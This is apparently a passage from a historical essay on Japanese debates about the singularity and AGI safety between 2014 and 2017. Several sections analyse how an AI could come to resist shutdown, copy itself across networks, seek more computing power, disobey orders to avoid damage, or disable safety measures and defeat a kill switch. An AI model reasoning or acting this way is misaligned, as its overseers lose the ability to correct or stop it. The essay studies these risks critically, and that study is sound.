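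Kurzweil arrived at 2045 as the date of the singularity mostly through arithmetic. Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015), a computer scientist at Kobe University, quoted his forecast that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second. Kurzweil put a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> and rounded the population up to 10<sup>10</sup>, so one such computer would match everyone alive. A trillion dollars would buy a billion of them, so he concluded that a single year's new machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. The calculation covers only hardware, and Arakawa and colleagues had already pointed out that Kurzweil did not explain how to create the software.

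Matsuda also treated strong AI, general AI and conscious AI as the same thing, and thought the Turing test could detect it. But a system could learn many skills without being conscious, and a program could imitate a person in conversation without being conscious or able to learn many skills. This affects his timetable, because a machine might pass the test in 2029 and still be far from able to improve itself.

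Before 2029, he expected people to increase their intelligence by working with narrow AI. He gave the example of chess, saying that a person and a computer together could beat either one alone. After that, he imagined people raising an AI like a child, in a robot's body or a simulated one.

This led to his most original point, that Japan might need its own strong AI with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit". Facts are the same whoever teaches them, he wrote, but a child's values come from conversations with its parents. He thought an AI raised by Westerners would have Christian values, while one raised by the Chinese would believe in China's central place in the world, and either would put Japan at a disadvantage.

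Matsuda noticed that a capable machine's values depend on how people train it, which is also where research on value alignment begins. But he asked which nation's values the machine would have, while Bostrom and others asked whether anyone could reliably give a machine any values at all. Matsuda's analogy with a child assumes that people can. His version of the problem seems to have originated in Japan.

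### A film, a special issue and a summit

In 2014 the subject reached a wider public through the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which opponents of AI attack a scientist and his colleagues then upload his mind to a computer. JSAI held a panel discussion on the film. Security engineers were interested too, and the Japan Network Security Association started a working group on the singularity that March, according to slides by Masayuki Hiroguchi (2014) of Ricoh Japan.

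The Information Processing Society of Japan then devoted much of the January 2015 issue of its magazine to the question of whether the singularity was 30 years away. Tsukamoto edited the feature, which had 13 other contributors, including AI researchers, philosophers and science fiction writers. He wrote that the idea was fairly popular in the West, where governments and companies were spending large sums on it, while Japan had hardly any budget for it and did not include it in its long-term science policy. He wanted the society's members to start a much bigger debate.

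In the article on business, *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト*, Hiroguchi (2015) wrote that the singularity was certain to arrive because America and Europe were heading straight for it. He told companies to develop its core technology, supply the parts around it, or apply it, as companies had done with the first computers. He then described the opportunities in each field, from vertical farms and artificial blood cells to driverless deliveries and algae that produce oil.

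Hiroguchi urged companies to be in a good position when the singularity came, but he also wrote that companies and even states might not exist afterwards, and that there was little point in thinking about that world yet. If companies might not exist, it is hard to see how being in a good position would help them.

Matsuda also ran a discussion series called the Singularity Salon. It inspired the larger "Tokyo Singularity Summit", which the Japanese edition of *WIRED* held on 29 September 2015 with the economy ministry as co-host. Tickets sold out quickly, and the organisers added a second room. More than 600 people came, the most for any *WIRED* event in Japan, according to Dentsu-ho. The ministry's involvement suggests that officials now saw the singularity as a respectable label for industrial policy, though it doesn't show that they believed in it.

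Most of the speakers talked about what Japan could build. Matsuo said that AI trained on large datasets favoured Google and Amazon, and that its main uses were in sales and advertising, a market of about 6 trillion yen in Japan. He said AI that could see and move would suit factories, farms, building sites and food processing, which were much larger markets where Japanese companies were strong. According to Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015), the closing discussion ended with a shared determination to create in Japan an AI equivalent to a whole human being.

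By August 2016 the popular weeklies were covering the singularity. The Japan Times (2016) summarised an article in *Shukan Shincho*, which said that in 2045 a computer with the intellectual power of the whole human race would cost $100, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. In a conversation for Dentsu-ho, Matsuda predicted that by 2045 people would probably be immortal unless they had an accident. He expected them to avoid accidents by staying at home, and joked about an age of "100 million total shut-ins".

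### A race that Japan might lose

Matsuda was much gloomier about Japan at the *WIRED* summit. He said that countries that achieved the singularity would gain immense power and the rest would become developing countries. He put the ratio of research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan at 100 to 10 to 1, and concluded that Japan was certain to lose if nothing changed.

Dentsu-ho's report of the talk gives no basis for Matsuda's spending ratio. JST estimated that Japan gave a tiny share of the talks at the international AGI conference, which fits the ratio, but that Europeans gave more talks than Americans did, which doesn't fit a tenfold American lead. Talks are a poor measure of spending, so Matsuda may still have been right, but he was probably giving a rough impression.

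He named four sources of hope: the whole brain architecture seminars, Dwango's laboratory, the government's AIRC, and PEZY Computing, a small company that designed supercomputers under Motoaki Saito, a former radiologist. PEZY had built two machines in 11 months and taken the top three places on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by performance per watt. Saito said that with enough money he could build an exascale computer by 2020. It would do 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, 100 times as many as Japan's K computer.

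Saito spoke at the summit about a "pre-singularity" that would arrive within ten years. In Dentsu-ho's account, he expected supercomputers to free people from all the problems of staying alive, and a nation's power to equal the power of its supercomputers. He said computers had become a trillion times faster between 1971 and 2011, and would be 1,126 trillion times faster by 2021. These numbers are 2<sup>40</sup> and 2<sup>50</sup>, the results of doubling every year for 40 and 50 years, so they look more like calculations from an assumed growth rate than measurements.

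He also planned to fit the equivalent of one brain's neurons and connections into 800 cubic centimetres. Dentsu-ho's shorter report of the same event describes a machine equivalent to 7.3 billion brains in six litres, which is about a billion times as many brains per litre. The larger figure may take into account the much higher speed of electronic circuits.

PEZY did not build either machine. In November 2017 Gyoukou, a supercomputer that used PEZY processors, ranked fourth in the world at about 19 petaflops, roughly a fiftieth of exascale. A month later, Tokyo prosecutors arrested Saito over government development subsidies, and a court later convicted him of fraud. The company continued to design processors. In 2022 an American machine, Frontier, became the first in the world ranking to pass exascale.

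Even if PEZY had succeeded, it would have supplied only the hardware. Matsuda told the young people in his audience that Saito would build the computers and that they should write the software, which nobody knew how to do.

Hiroguchi put the argument about competition even more starkly. He wrote that India had trailed Britain for almost 300 years after losing the industrial revolution to it, and that a country that lost the race to the singularity would never get a second chance. The comparison leaves out that Britain ruled India for much of that time, so India's late adoption of machines wasn't the only reason it stayed poor.

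Others thought Japan could still compete. *人工知能の近未来*, published by the policy institute NIRA (2015), contains interviews with five specialists, of whom Matsuo was the most hopeful. He said that JSAI had about 3,000 members, compared with about 5,000 in an international society, and that language was no handicap because AI consists of algorithms. He said Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained a new generation of engineers in deep learning, and that its ageing population gave it a greater need for AI than countries with plenty of workers.

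Masakazu Kobayashi of KDDI's research institute replied to this kind of optimism in the same set of interviews. He said Japanese universities and companies had missed the opportunity deep learning offered in 2006, and that new institutes would waste taxpayers' money if they were only for show. He would have preferred individual researchers with broader knowledge and better judgement.

### The sceptics

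Matsuo was also one of the best-known sceptics. He had helped found the whole brain architecture group, but he did not expect the singularity. His colleagues were more willing to use the word. In March 2015 the electronics engineers' journal published an article whose title means "AGI will bring about the technological singularity" (Yamakawa, Ichise and Inoue, 2015).

In his popular 2015 book on whether AI will surpass people, Matsuo distinguished intelligence from life. Living things want to survive and reproduce because evolution gave them those drives, but a learning program has no such history. He thought a program that could learn to pick out the important features of the world would still be a very long way from having a will of its own or redesigning AI.

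He told NIRA that AI is a subsystem of human society because it finds good ways to reach goals that people have set. He expected people to use AI and never to be used by it. Even if AI passed the level of the human brain, he found it hard to imagine AI creating AI.

The point about drives is a good answer to films in which robots come to hate people, but it doesn't rule out the danger. A machine with no survival instinct could still have a reason to prevent a shutdown, because a shutdown would stop it from reaching almost any goal people gave it. Bostrom had made this argument in *Superintelligence* a year earlier. Matsuo's doubt about AI creating AI has become harder to defend, since the leading laboratories now use their own systems for a growing share of their research.

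Noriko Arai, who directed the project to get a program into the University of Tokyo, was sceptical about deep learning. Her program had scored about 50 in mock examinations, on a scale where 50 is the average. She compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising data, and said it could never understand meaning. She did not believe that a machine with better examination scores would make rational judgements beyond human ability.

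Arai based her view on test results, but she underestimated how far learning systems could develop. Hiroguchi expected much more of future machines. He wrote that a machine that could work out its own methods might take on famous mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

Hideyuki Tokuda of Keio University accepted much of what Kurzweil said about technology but doubted that society would keep up. He had interviewed Kurzweil for the broadcaster NHK after Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. In *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点*, his article for the January 2015 issue, Tokuda (2015) observed that Kurzweil persuades people largely with a logarithmic chart on which the origin of life, the invention of printing and the computer all seem to lead towards one point.

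Tokuda gave Japanese traffic law as a counterexample. Robots could already walk, but anyone who wanted to run one on a public road had to fit it with brake lights and indicators so that it counted as a vehicle. The Italian town of Peccioli, by contrast, had given robots their own lane. After the 2011 earthquake, organisations had shared personal data to help rescuers despite the privacy rules, and more than three years later nobody had changed the law to allow this. He expected people to readily accept new treatments for disease, but not human beings who were no longer biological.

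This objection is strong against Kurzweil's picture of ordinary life in 2045 but weaker against the singularity itself, because a company could develop a self-improving program in its own data centre without waiting for changes to the traffic law.

Yukio-Pegio Gunji, a theoretical biologist at Waseda University, rejected the comparison between people and machines. In his essay in the same issue, *Singularity* (2014), subtitled "Nothing Changes", he argued that a computer can be said to have overtaken people only if both are measured on a single scale. He gave the example of two people eating grilled saury, a popular autumn fish. Each has a particular experience of the taste, and neither experience is better. Similarly, a computer that tasted saury wouldn't make it pointless for Gunji to eat it.

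Gunji considered mind uploading an illusion because of how he thought the brain interprets what it senses. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a system starts with a set of hypotheses and uses new data to choose among them. Gunji compared this to a climber who feels only the slope underfoot and may stop on a minor peak. He thought people also do something like the reverse, revising their initial hypotheses by seeing the situation in a different way. There is no single correct way to do this, so any program that did it would be only one possible model and could not replace a particular person's judgement.

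Gunji may be right about experience, but most worries about superintelligence don't depend on it. A machine can take over someone's job, or the electricity supply, without experiencing anything. Gunji admitted that machine intelligence might intrude on human society and answered that living things have always had to cope with outside intrusions, which is true, but many species have not survived them.

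Osamu Sakura, who studies science and society at the University of Tokyo, thought people were making too much of the singularity. He told NIRA that cars had long been faster than people and calculators more accurate, so people could live with cleverer machines too. He wanted society to agree on its goals for AI before technical developments determined the outcome.

*How should we advance the research and development of AI* (Hori, 2015) proposed principles for designing AI and avoided the argument about whether the singularity would happen. This was sensible, since researchers who disagreed about 2045 still had to decide what to build. The argument continued, and JSAI's journal began a series called "Singularity and AI" in July 2017.

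### How much attention danger received

Opportunity got the most space in these debates. It takes up most of Hiroguchi's article and was the main subject of the *WIRED* summit. National competition came next, often as the reason for acting quickly. Disbelief was common among specialists. In her foreword to the interviews, NIRA's Reiko Kanda wrote that most of the five took a cool view of AI surpassing people, though all agreed that society should prepare for its effects.

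Danger received the least attention. Dentsu-ho named 12 speakers at the summit, and only Ichisugi appears to have given a talk mainly about risk and safety. Hiroguchi gave regulation one short paragraph, comparing superintelligence to nuclear technology and genetic engineering. Three of NIRA's five interviewees mentioned a danger other than unemployment, each in a few sentences. Kobayashi worried about weapons that choose their own targets, and Sakura about small mistakes that cause large accidents. Tsukamoto thought an AI might somehow become malicious, and hoped people could use wearable computers to keep AI under the control of their own brains.

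Matsuda took the danger more seriously than most. His article for the January 2015 issue was titled *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence*. In his 2014 paper he compared American military drones to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and wrote that nobody could guarantee the drones would not malfunction. He also cited Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who expected godlike machines to destroy humanity.

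Matsuda didn't connect the danger of superintelligence to the race to build it. If a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, the country that builds it first gains nothing. A country that believes it will get no second chance is also likely to spend less time on safety. Matsuda's examples of danger came from American films and a foreign researcher, while his most distinctive argument was about giving AI Japanese values.

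## What AGI researchers proposed about danger and control

Two founders of whole brain architecture, Ichisugi and Yamakawa, wrote about the dangers of AGI as well as how to build it. Ichisugi proposed limits on what intelligent robots could do and on who could own them. Yamakawa worried more about the number of people and machines that might one day be able to destroy humanity.

In May 2014, shortly before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Ichisugi presented his proposals in his two-page paper on the feasibility of AGI. The only work on safety he cited was a 2013 article by the Japanese safety engineer Masao Mukaidono in a journal about inspection technology.

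### How an artificial brain would differ from a natural one

Ichisugi expected an artificial brain to discover knowledge and solve problems about as well as a person, because a machine modelled on the human brain would share its limits. If a robot with such a brain grew up among people, it would learn common sense as they do, starting with simple facts such as that objects make a noise when they collide. But its speed and memory would depend only on cost, so anyone who paid for good enough hardware could raise them far above the human level.

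He was more concerned that an artificial brain has no fixed lifespan and can easily modify and copy itself. He wrote that these features could be seriously dangerous and needed careful countermeasures, but he didn't describe how they would cause harm. One possibility is that they remove limits that protect people from one another. A dictator, for example, eventually dies and can't rewrite his own brain or be in two countries at once. A machine with a harmful goal could pursue it for centuries, delete its designers' restrictions, and keep running as a copy if someone destroyed its original computer.

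Engineers would build an artificial brain to be useful, not to leave offspring, so Ichisugi saw no need to copy human drives and wanted designers to choose new ones.

### Three safety measures and a household robot

Ichisugi took from Mukaidono the idea of inherent safety, the engineering principle of reducing the source of danger itself instead of adding guards against it. A factory can put a fence around a powerful robot arm, but someone may leave the gate open. A slow, light arm is safer with or without a fence. A moving arm's energy is proportional to its mass and to the square of its speed, so slowing a 4-kilogram arm from 2 metres a second to half a metre a second cuts its energy from 8 joules to half a joule.

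Ichisugi extended the principle from movement to intelligence. He thought robots on the market should have only as much ability to move, learn and reason as they needed. A laundry robot, for example, could be strong enough to lift a full basket but not a person, and able to learn the layout of the house but not chemistry. Its makers could also leave out any means of copying its software to another machine. Ichisugi didn't apply the principle to copying, but doing so would be natural, since he counted copying among the most serious dangers.

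Inherent safety is harder to apply to intelligence than to movement. Engineers can measure an arm's energy in joules, but they have no agreed unit for learning or reasoning. To decide how little ability a robot needs, they also have to know its task, and an AGI is supposed to handle tasks its designers did not foresee. If manufacturers applied the principle strictly, they would return to narrow AI, at least for the products they sell.

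His next measure concerned the reward system, which determines the outcomes the robot learns to seek or avoid. He suggested that the robot should find success at its intended tasks pleasant and physical shocks unpleasant, so that it would not fall over and break too easily. He recognised that an aversion to shocks could grow into a desire for self-preservation, so he advised designers to make the aversion no stronger than necessary and give priority to serving people.

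Suppose the laundry robot gets 1 point for carrying a basket upstairs and has a 1% chance of falling. If the penalty for a fall is 50 points, the expected loss is half a point, and the robot makes the trip. If the penalty is 500 points, the expected loss is 5 points, and the robot stays at the bottom of the stairs. With no penalty, it would have no reason to be careful and might soon break. The designers need a number in between, and they would have to get it right for thousands of situations, including some where the robot should risk damage to protect a child.

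Ichisugi's remaining proposal was for governments to regulate the development, manufacture and possession of highly intelligent robots as potentially dangerous objects and weapons. He distinguished accidents, such as faults and runaway behaviour, from deliberate misuse, and intended regulation to reduce both. He did not draft any rules. Rules for the household robot might include a licence for the manufacturer, registration for the owner, and an exemption for models too weak and simple to do much harm.

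He needed the law as well as good design because design protects less against misuse than against accidents. A weak arm limits the damage whether the robot malfunctions or a burglar takes control of it, but the reward system helps mainly with accidents. It could even make misuse worse, because a robot that readily sacrifices itself for whoever gives the orders would make a good weapon.

### Competition and Ichisugi's later view

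Manufacturers would have a commercial reason to ignore Ichisugi's advice about minimum ability. A family choosing between a robot that does the laundry and one that also cooks and looks after a grandparent will probably want the more capable one if they can afford it. The more capable robot may cost no more, if Yamakawa was right that general products push out specialised ones. A company could develop one general artificial brain and copy it into every robot it sold, while a competitor that followed Ichisugi would have to design a limited brain for each product.

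Regulation is the best answer to this objection because it would apply to every manufacturer, just as carmakers don't lose customers by fitting seat belts that their competitors must fit too. But Japanese law would not bind foreign companies, and many speakers in the singularity debate were urging Japan to move faster to avoid falling behind foreign competitors. Ichisugi's proposals also suit robots better than programs. An AGI in a data centre has no arms whose strength could be limited, and its owner could profit from it without putting it on the market.

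By September 2015 Ichisugi was discussing more extreme dangers. According to Dentsu-ho's summary of his talk at the *WIRED* summit, he divided the risks by period. In the short term AI would be only a tool, so he thought it inconceivable that it would wipe out humanity, but people might use it for weapons, crime or world domination. In the medium term AI would surpass people, and a runaway system might disable all the safety measures itself.

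The medium-term danger is a good argument for building inherent safety into a robot's body. A clever program might switch off a monitor, but it can't use a motor the robot doesn't have. The argument is weaker for building inherent safety into the robot's intelligence, since a program that can modify itself might add the abilities its designers left out.

Ichisugi also considered whether AI could succeed humanity if people degenerated or died out. He thought not, because artificial things lack the resilience of living ones and would probably perish too. This is compatible with his earlier point that an artificial brain has no fixed lifespan, since even a program that never ages needs electricity and spare parts, which people supply. Yamakawa later studied the same problem in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, which examined why an AI might pursue long-term survival and what technology it would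 need to operate by itself in the physical world.

Ichisugi concluded that people had to remain the masters and users of AI, and he kept trying to build it. Ichisugi and colleagues (2025) presented a design for a brain-like AGI in May 2025, when he planned to retire at the end of the fiscal year.

### Self-preservation as a by-product

Ichisugi thought engineers would build self-preservation into a robot and could therefore keep it weak. In his August 2015 interview, Yamakawa explained how it could appear in a machine not designed to have it. He credited the argument to Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher.

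An AI given the single goal of winning at chess needs to keep accumulating knowledge, which it can't do with the power off, so it has a reason to copy itself to other computers over the internet. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win. These begin as means of winning but can become goals themselves. Yamakawa warned that aggression towards people might emerge at some point in such a chain of goals. He blamed the habit of treating AI as a tool and giving it goals too directly.

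The argument applies only to a machine that can represent the fact that it runs on a computer, work out that people can turn it off, and act outside the game. Ordinary chess programs don't meet these conditions because they deal only with the board. An AGI is much more likely to meet them.

If the argument is right, Ichisugi's reward system would not be enough. Suppose the household robot earns 10 points a day for its work. It would miss out on 300 points during a month in the repair shop, even if its designers set no penalty for damage. Raising the reward for service would increase that loss, so giving priority to service could strengthen the drive Ichisugi wanted to keep weak.

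A slide in Yamakawa's 2017 lecture shows a robot disobeying an order so that it doesn't break, which he described as an unexpected decision that may be right in some sense. An owner who orders a robot down stairs it can't manage might be glad if it refused. But the same behaviour would be dangerous if the robot had been ordered to shut down.

He was fairly optimistic about this kind of risk in 2015. He thought de Garis's assumption that a superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity was unrealistic, but he also thought the harm would be too great to ignore the possibility. He agreed with Bostrom that people needed to design AI's values and contain it properly. He believed that people could make the risk small enough if they studied methods of control thoroughly before AI surpassed humans.

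### Happiness and survival

Designers have to choose an AI's values before they can build them in. Yamakawa recalled an ethics specialist at a conference saying that human ethics contains contradictions and is therefore hard to write out logically. He himself proposed that advanced AI, and any community of such AIs, should have two top goals, "the happiness of all" and "the survival of humanity".

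Yamakawa thought that the goals of individual happiness and human survival conflicted. If people became more alike, they might get along better and be happier, but a single threat may kill everybody in a uniform group. Diversity makes a species more likely to survive, but it isn't always comfortable for the individuals who have to live differently. For example, a settlement on Mars might save humanity from a pandemic on Earth, but the settlers would have a harder life than the people who stayed behind. Yamakawa hoped that AI would find the right balance.

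The conflict may be less general than he suggested. Many people enjoy being different, and some of the greatest threats to survival come from wars between groups that differ. Asking AI to strike the balance is also a problem, because it would then decide how much happiness some people should give up for the safety of others. In his 2017 lecture, Yamakawa listed an organisation's highest-level decisions among the work in which people would keep an advantage over AI, and this decision seems at least as high-level as those.

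In Yamakawa's vision of July 2015, which he called EcSIA, short for "Ecosystem of Shared Intelligent Agents", people had a part in the decision. In the Japanese version, AI eases the conflict between happiness and survival so that people can have more of both. Many kinds of AI, held as common property, form an ecosystem with people, some of whom have enhanced their abilities. The ecosystem is as vast and complex as nature. People can't fully understand it, but they control it gently, and everyone receives a share of the wealth it produces.

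The English version in his interview with the Future of Life Institute differs slightly from the Japanese. In it, the balance between happiness and survival is "under the purview of a superintelligence", and humans control the ecosystem's basic directions. This makes the superintelligence more prominent, though the translators may be responsible.

Yamakawa did not explain how gentle control would work on an ecosystem more intelligent than the people controlling it. People do control some things they don't fully understand, such as when foresters manage woods without knowing everything that lives in them, or central banks influence economies they can't predict well. But unlike a forest, a machine with goals of its own might anticipate its controllers' plans and try to defeat them.

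### A soft singularity and a fast one

Yamakawa hoped for a "soft" singularity and wanted to avoid a "hard" one that hurt large numbers of people. Ideally, he said, people would suddenly notice that the singularity was already over and that more of their neighbours were living without working, with nobody any less happy. He expected the singularity to be an era lasting several years or more than a decade, because human researchers would already be using AI to speed up their work before AI could improve itself alone.

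His forecasts for AGI were early. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had estimated 2023 in a survey around 2011 or 2012, and he was inclined to agree with Kurzweil's estimate of 2029. WBAI's official goal of about 2030 was the average of estimates by people involved in the organisation. People who join an organisation to build AGI are likely to think it achievable soon, so the average reflects their hopes more than the state of the technology.

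Kurzweil allowed 16 years to get from human-level AI to the singularity, but Yamakawa thought a few days or a few months might be enough. He reasoned that a human-level AGI could do AI research, so its owners could quickly create large numbers of AI researchers that worked day and night. He also expected investment to surge as soon as general systems became economically valuable. He accepted that a bottleneck, such as a need for enormous amounts of electricity, might slow this down.

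Yamakawa also pointed to shogi, in which one or a few programmers had taken programs from the level of the top players to a superhuman level within a few years. This supports a forecast of years. His argument for days also required the AI to replace the programmers and speed up everything else they depended on, including experiments and access to computers. A million artificial researchers sharing one data centre would have to wait for computer time.

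The soft singularity and the fast one are compatible if most of the gradual change comes before human-level AGI. Society would have to be ready by then, since no government can reorganise its economy in a few days. Yamakawa feared that AI would widen the gap between those who could use it and those who couldn't, and that the resulting anger could lead to war. He suggested a basic income of 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month for everyone in Japan. At 75,000 yen for about 127 million people, this would cost roughly 114 trillion yen a year, more than the national government's general budget for 2017. The basic income could replace some existing benefits, but adopting it would still take years of political argument.

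### The network kill switch

Yamakawa made a more immediate proposal for control in March 2017, at the communications ministry's AI forum in Tokyo. He suggested a network "kill switch" as one way to limit the autonomy of AI running in the cloud. He told the Future of Life Institute that the panel had discussed how autonomy is both useful and risky, in a human subordinate as well as in an AI, and the importance of setting limits.

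His own example of the chess machine shows that cutting off the original program does little good once it has copied itself to computers elsewhere. The operators would have to act before it spread, or cut off every place it might have reached, including services that hospitals and banks rely on. They might also have very little time if superintelligence arrived within days. A kill switch would be more useful against an ordinary fault or a less capable system, where nothing is working against the operators.

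Yamakawa also predicted that people would build AI to monitor other AI, and that the United Nations, governments and companies would control the technology together. He hoped Japan could become a trusted adviser on managing AI. If a genius completed AGI overnight, he wanted that person to consult Japan, preferably through WBAI.

Yamakawa has since become more doubtful about control. In a 2024 article for a university journal in Niigata, he wrote that people might struggle to control superintelligence, and that alignment research was limited because it treated superintelligence only as a tool. He proposed recognising that superintelligences have rights and working towards "mutual alignment", in which both sides respect each other's dignity and adjust to each other. He is now a director of the AI Alignment Network.

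### Too many people with a red button

When the Future of Life Institute asked Yamakawa about the greatest risk from AGI, he said he feared that too many decision-makers would become able to destroy humanity.

The interviewers asked about the Dwango laboratory's website, which had discussed existential risk using Easter Island as an analogy. The website's text no longer seems to be available, and the interviewers' question is the only trace of it. In a popular account of the island's history, which archaeologists dispute, the inhabitants cut down their trees, their society collapsed, and they had nowhere else to go. The laboratory may have meant that humanity is similarly isolated on Earth. Yamakawa didn't discuss the island in his reply, but he warned that a literal Japanese translation of "existential risk" would be hard for Japanese people to understand.

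He explained his fear by comparing two situations. In the first, people stand in a large field with bamboo spears. They may kill one another, but they are very unlikely to kill everyone. In the second, they are in a small room and each has a bomb, so any one of them could kill everyone. Ten people in the room might watch and trust one another, but nobody can imagine trusting 10 billion.

Technology makes weapons more powerful and easier to obtain, and it weakens the protection of distance, which was once the best defence. AI could speed this up by helping many countries acquire intercontinental missiles or helping people develop dangerous substances. Defences improve too, but usually in response to new weapons, so Yamakawa thought there would inevitably be periods when humanity could destroy itself and could not prevent it. Advanced AIs that made their own decisions would increase the number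 of actors.

In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees had already warned that advances in biotechnology could allow small groups or even individuals to cause mass death. Yamakawa extended this concern to AI, both as a source of weapons and as something that might possess them itself.

He also suggested calculating the danger as a "half-life" for humanity. Suppose that *N* actors can each destroy the world, and that each has the same small probability *p* of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that humanity survives a year is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or approximately *e*<sup>−*Np*</sup>, and the chance that it survives *t* years is about *e*<sup>−*Npt*</sup>. The half-life is the time it takes for this chance to fall to one half, which is ln 2/(*Np*), or about 0.69/(*Np*), years.

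Yamakawa mentioned a model with 10 million people but did not say how likely each was to press the "big red button". If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total risk would be 1% a year, and the chance that someone had pressed it would reach 50% after about 69 years. At the same individual probability, reaching 50% would take 69 million years with ten actors and about 25 days with 10 billion. The total risk therefore depends as much on the number of actors as on how dangerous each one is.

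The result depends heavily on the assumption that the actors are independent. If all 10 million either pressed the button together or not at all, the yearly risk would be one in a billion and the half-life nearly 700 million years. Real people fall somewhere in between, because they imitate one another and respond to the same crises. For a given *p*, then, independence is the pessimistic assumption. But a crisis can also raise *p* itself, since people are more likely to use terrible weapons during a war.

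Copies of an AI are particularly important because 10 million copies of one program may all make the same choice in similar situations. They would then be closer to one actor than to 10 million, and their safety would depend on whether that program is safe.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally dangerous. In the example, adding one person with a 1% chance of pressing the button each year would double the total risk and cut the half-life to about 35 years. A government might therefore gain more by finding a few dangerous people than by making everyone slightly more peaceful. Yamakawa recognised that people would try to stop one another and that including this would make the calculation very complicated. If people stopped nine out of ten attempts, the half-life would rise to about 690 years. He wasn't sure how valuable such a calculation would be, a reasonable doubt because nobody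 knows *p*.

He was sure it was not too early to work on safety. He wanted researchers to correct for normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will continue to be all right because they have been so far.

### Space, diversity and the survival of intelligence

Yamakawa had no complete solution. He mainly suggested using AI to speed up space exploration, so that people would again be spread too widely for any single weapon to reach everyone. He also thought that a wider variety of humans, AIs and combinations of the two would make it more likely that some survived.

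In Dentsu-ho's 2016 panel discussion *A→I Artificial Intelligence*, he said that more than 99% of species had died out and that he found it hard to imagine humanity lasting in its present form for another 500,000 years. The next year he told the Future of Life Institute that, in his very personal view, intelligence was what deserved to survive. He said people could send hardy organisms, like the microscopic water bear, into space in the hope that intelligent life would develop on other planets. If people made spreading intelligence their purpose, he said, they could greatly reduce existential risk.

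This reduces the risk mainly by changing what counts as survival. Yamakawa acknowledged that it would literally mean abandoning humanity, though he thought humanity might live on in another form. It would not help people alive during a catastrophe, and it is hard to reconcile with the top goals he had proposed two years earlier, which were the happiness of all and the survival of humanity.

### Open development as a safety measure

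Yamakawa's fear of too many powerful actors seems to conflict with WBAI's mission. WBAI wanted to develop AGI openly, and in his 2017 lecture Yamakawa set a target of 10,000 engineers for its development community. He and Nakamura had used the phrase "democratization of AGI" to mean making research tools available to everyone. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he warned that existential risk would increase if the power to destroy humanity became "democratized".

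He replied that an AGI that many people built together would belong to all of humanity. He believed that the first AGI was especially important, and said in the lecture that he wanted it to be a global public good that was kind to everyone.

This is a good answer to Ichisugi's fear that a company or government that controlled the only AGI might use it to dominate everyone else. But it doesn't address the fear about the red button, which is about how many people can use a dangerous technology, whoever owns it. A country can own a nuclear power station on behalf of all its citizens without letting each of them operate it. If anyone can download a piece of software, however, its developers can't take it back or choose who runs it.

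If releasing a dangerous system raised the number of capable actors from ten to 10 million, the half-life in the formula would be a million times shorter, unless openness also made people less likely to misuse the system or better at stopping those who did. In the 2016 discussion that Dentsu-ho published, the information researcher Dominique Chen argued for letting more people examine AI, so that it was less of a black box and good ideas were more likely to emerge. More scrutiny could reveal faults and help defenders, but they would have to stop nearly every attack to make up for a millionfold increase in possible attackers.

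Yamakawa expected the first AGI to share human values because it would resemble the brain. But he said in 2015 that once AI began to design its own successors, they might not keep that resemblance, and so might not be as kind. In 2017 he estimated that this could happen within months.

The conflict was not urgent in 2017, because WBAI's software could run simulated animals in mazes but was useless as a weapon. An organisation can publish its early work and become more careful as its systems grow more capable. In a 2015 interview, Yamakawa said WBAI would disclose technical information "appropriately" to support discussion with specialists in ethics, economics and other fields, which would allow this approach. He did not say what WBAI would withhold or who would decide.

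## Ethics committees, social scientists and the 2017 guidelines

In January 2014 JSAI relaunched its journal with a cover drawing of a robot that looked like a young woman, holding a broom and with a power cable running into her back. Critics objected that a learned society was presenting housework as women's work and a woman as a household appliance, while defenders saw an ordinary picture in the style of Japanese comics. The editors replied that they had not meant to discriminate, but regretted not taking more care over the impression the cover gave.

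According to JSAI's meeting papers, the directors were still discussing the journal's cover design on 23 May 2014. At the same meeting they unanimously approved the "revival" of an ethics committee, which implies that an earlier one had lapsed. That September the journal ran a feature on a society full of AI technology. In January 2015 it published an article reviewing the cover dispute, to accompany that year's new covers.

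Matsuo, who had been editor-in-chief when the robot appeared on the cover, became the committee's chair. He later said that JSAI set up the committee because the public was paying more attention to AI, but at least one person who commented on its work in 2017 believed that the cover had led to it. The dates fit both explanations. The dispute showed AI researchers that outsiders could object to the future they were imagining, although nobody involved feared what the robot might do.

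The committee probably dated from May 2014, although Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that it dated from May 2015. Matsuo was still choosing members in September 2014, and the committee held its second meeting on 9 February 2015.

### What the committee discussed first

Most of the founding members were AI researchers, including Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori and Hideaki Takeda. The others included the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase and the business consultant Makoto Shiono. Arisa Ema, who studies science and society at the University of Tokyo, joined later.

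At the February 2015 meeting, the members looked at the Future of Life Institute's open letter and Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, then considered issuing a statement of their own. They thought it should probably address citizens and raise awareness of AI's less visible effects. According to the committee's minutes, one such effect was that society might come to value quick judgement based on a broad view more than slow thought, which the members considered a question of human dignity.

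The specialists disagreed about the singularity. Some saw no prospect of a machine that could truly redesign itself, at least in the next ten years. Others thought this did not matter, because the threat was a superintelligence that nobody could understand or control, however it came about. They agreed that the singularity was possible within a century. They were discussing loss of control in early 2015, when most public debate was about jobs.

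The first public debate took place on 1 June 2015 in a full lecture hall at JSAI's convention in Hakodate. Matsuo asked the panel three questions, and JSAI's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2016) records the answers.

The panellists mostly agreed that AI would change work but not eliminate it. Takeda pointed out that people had moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Nishida expected more demand for outstanding teachers, researchers and science communicators, but much less for university professors who do all three jobs reasonably well. He also expected teaching AI about human society to become a new occupation.

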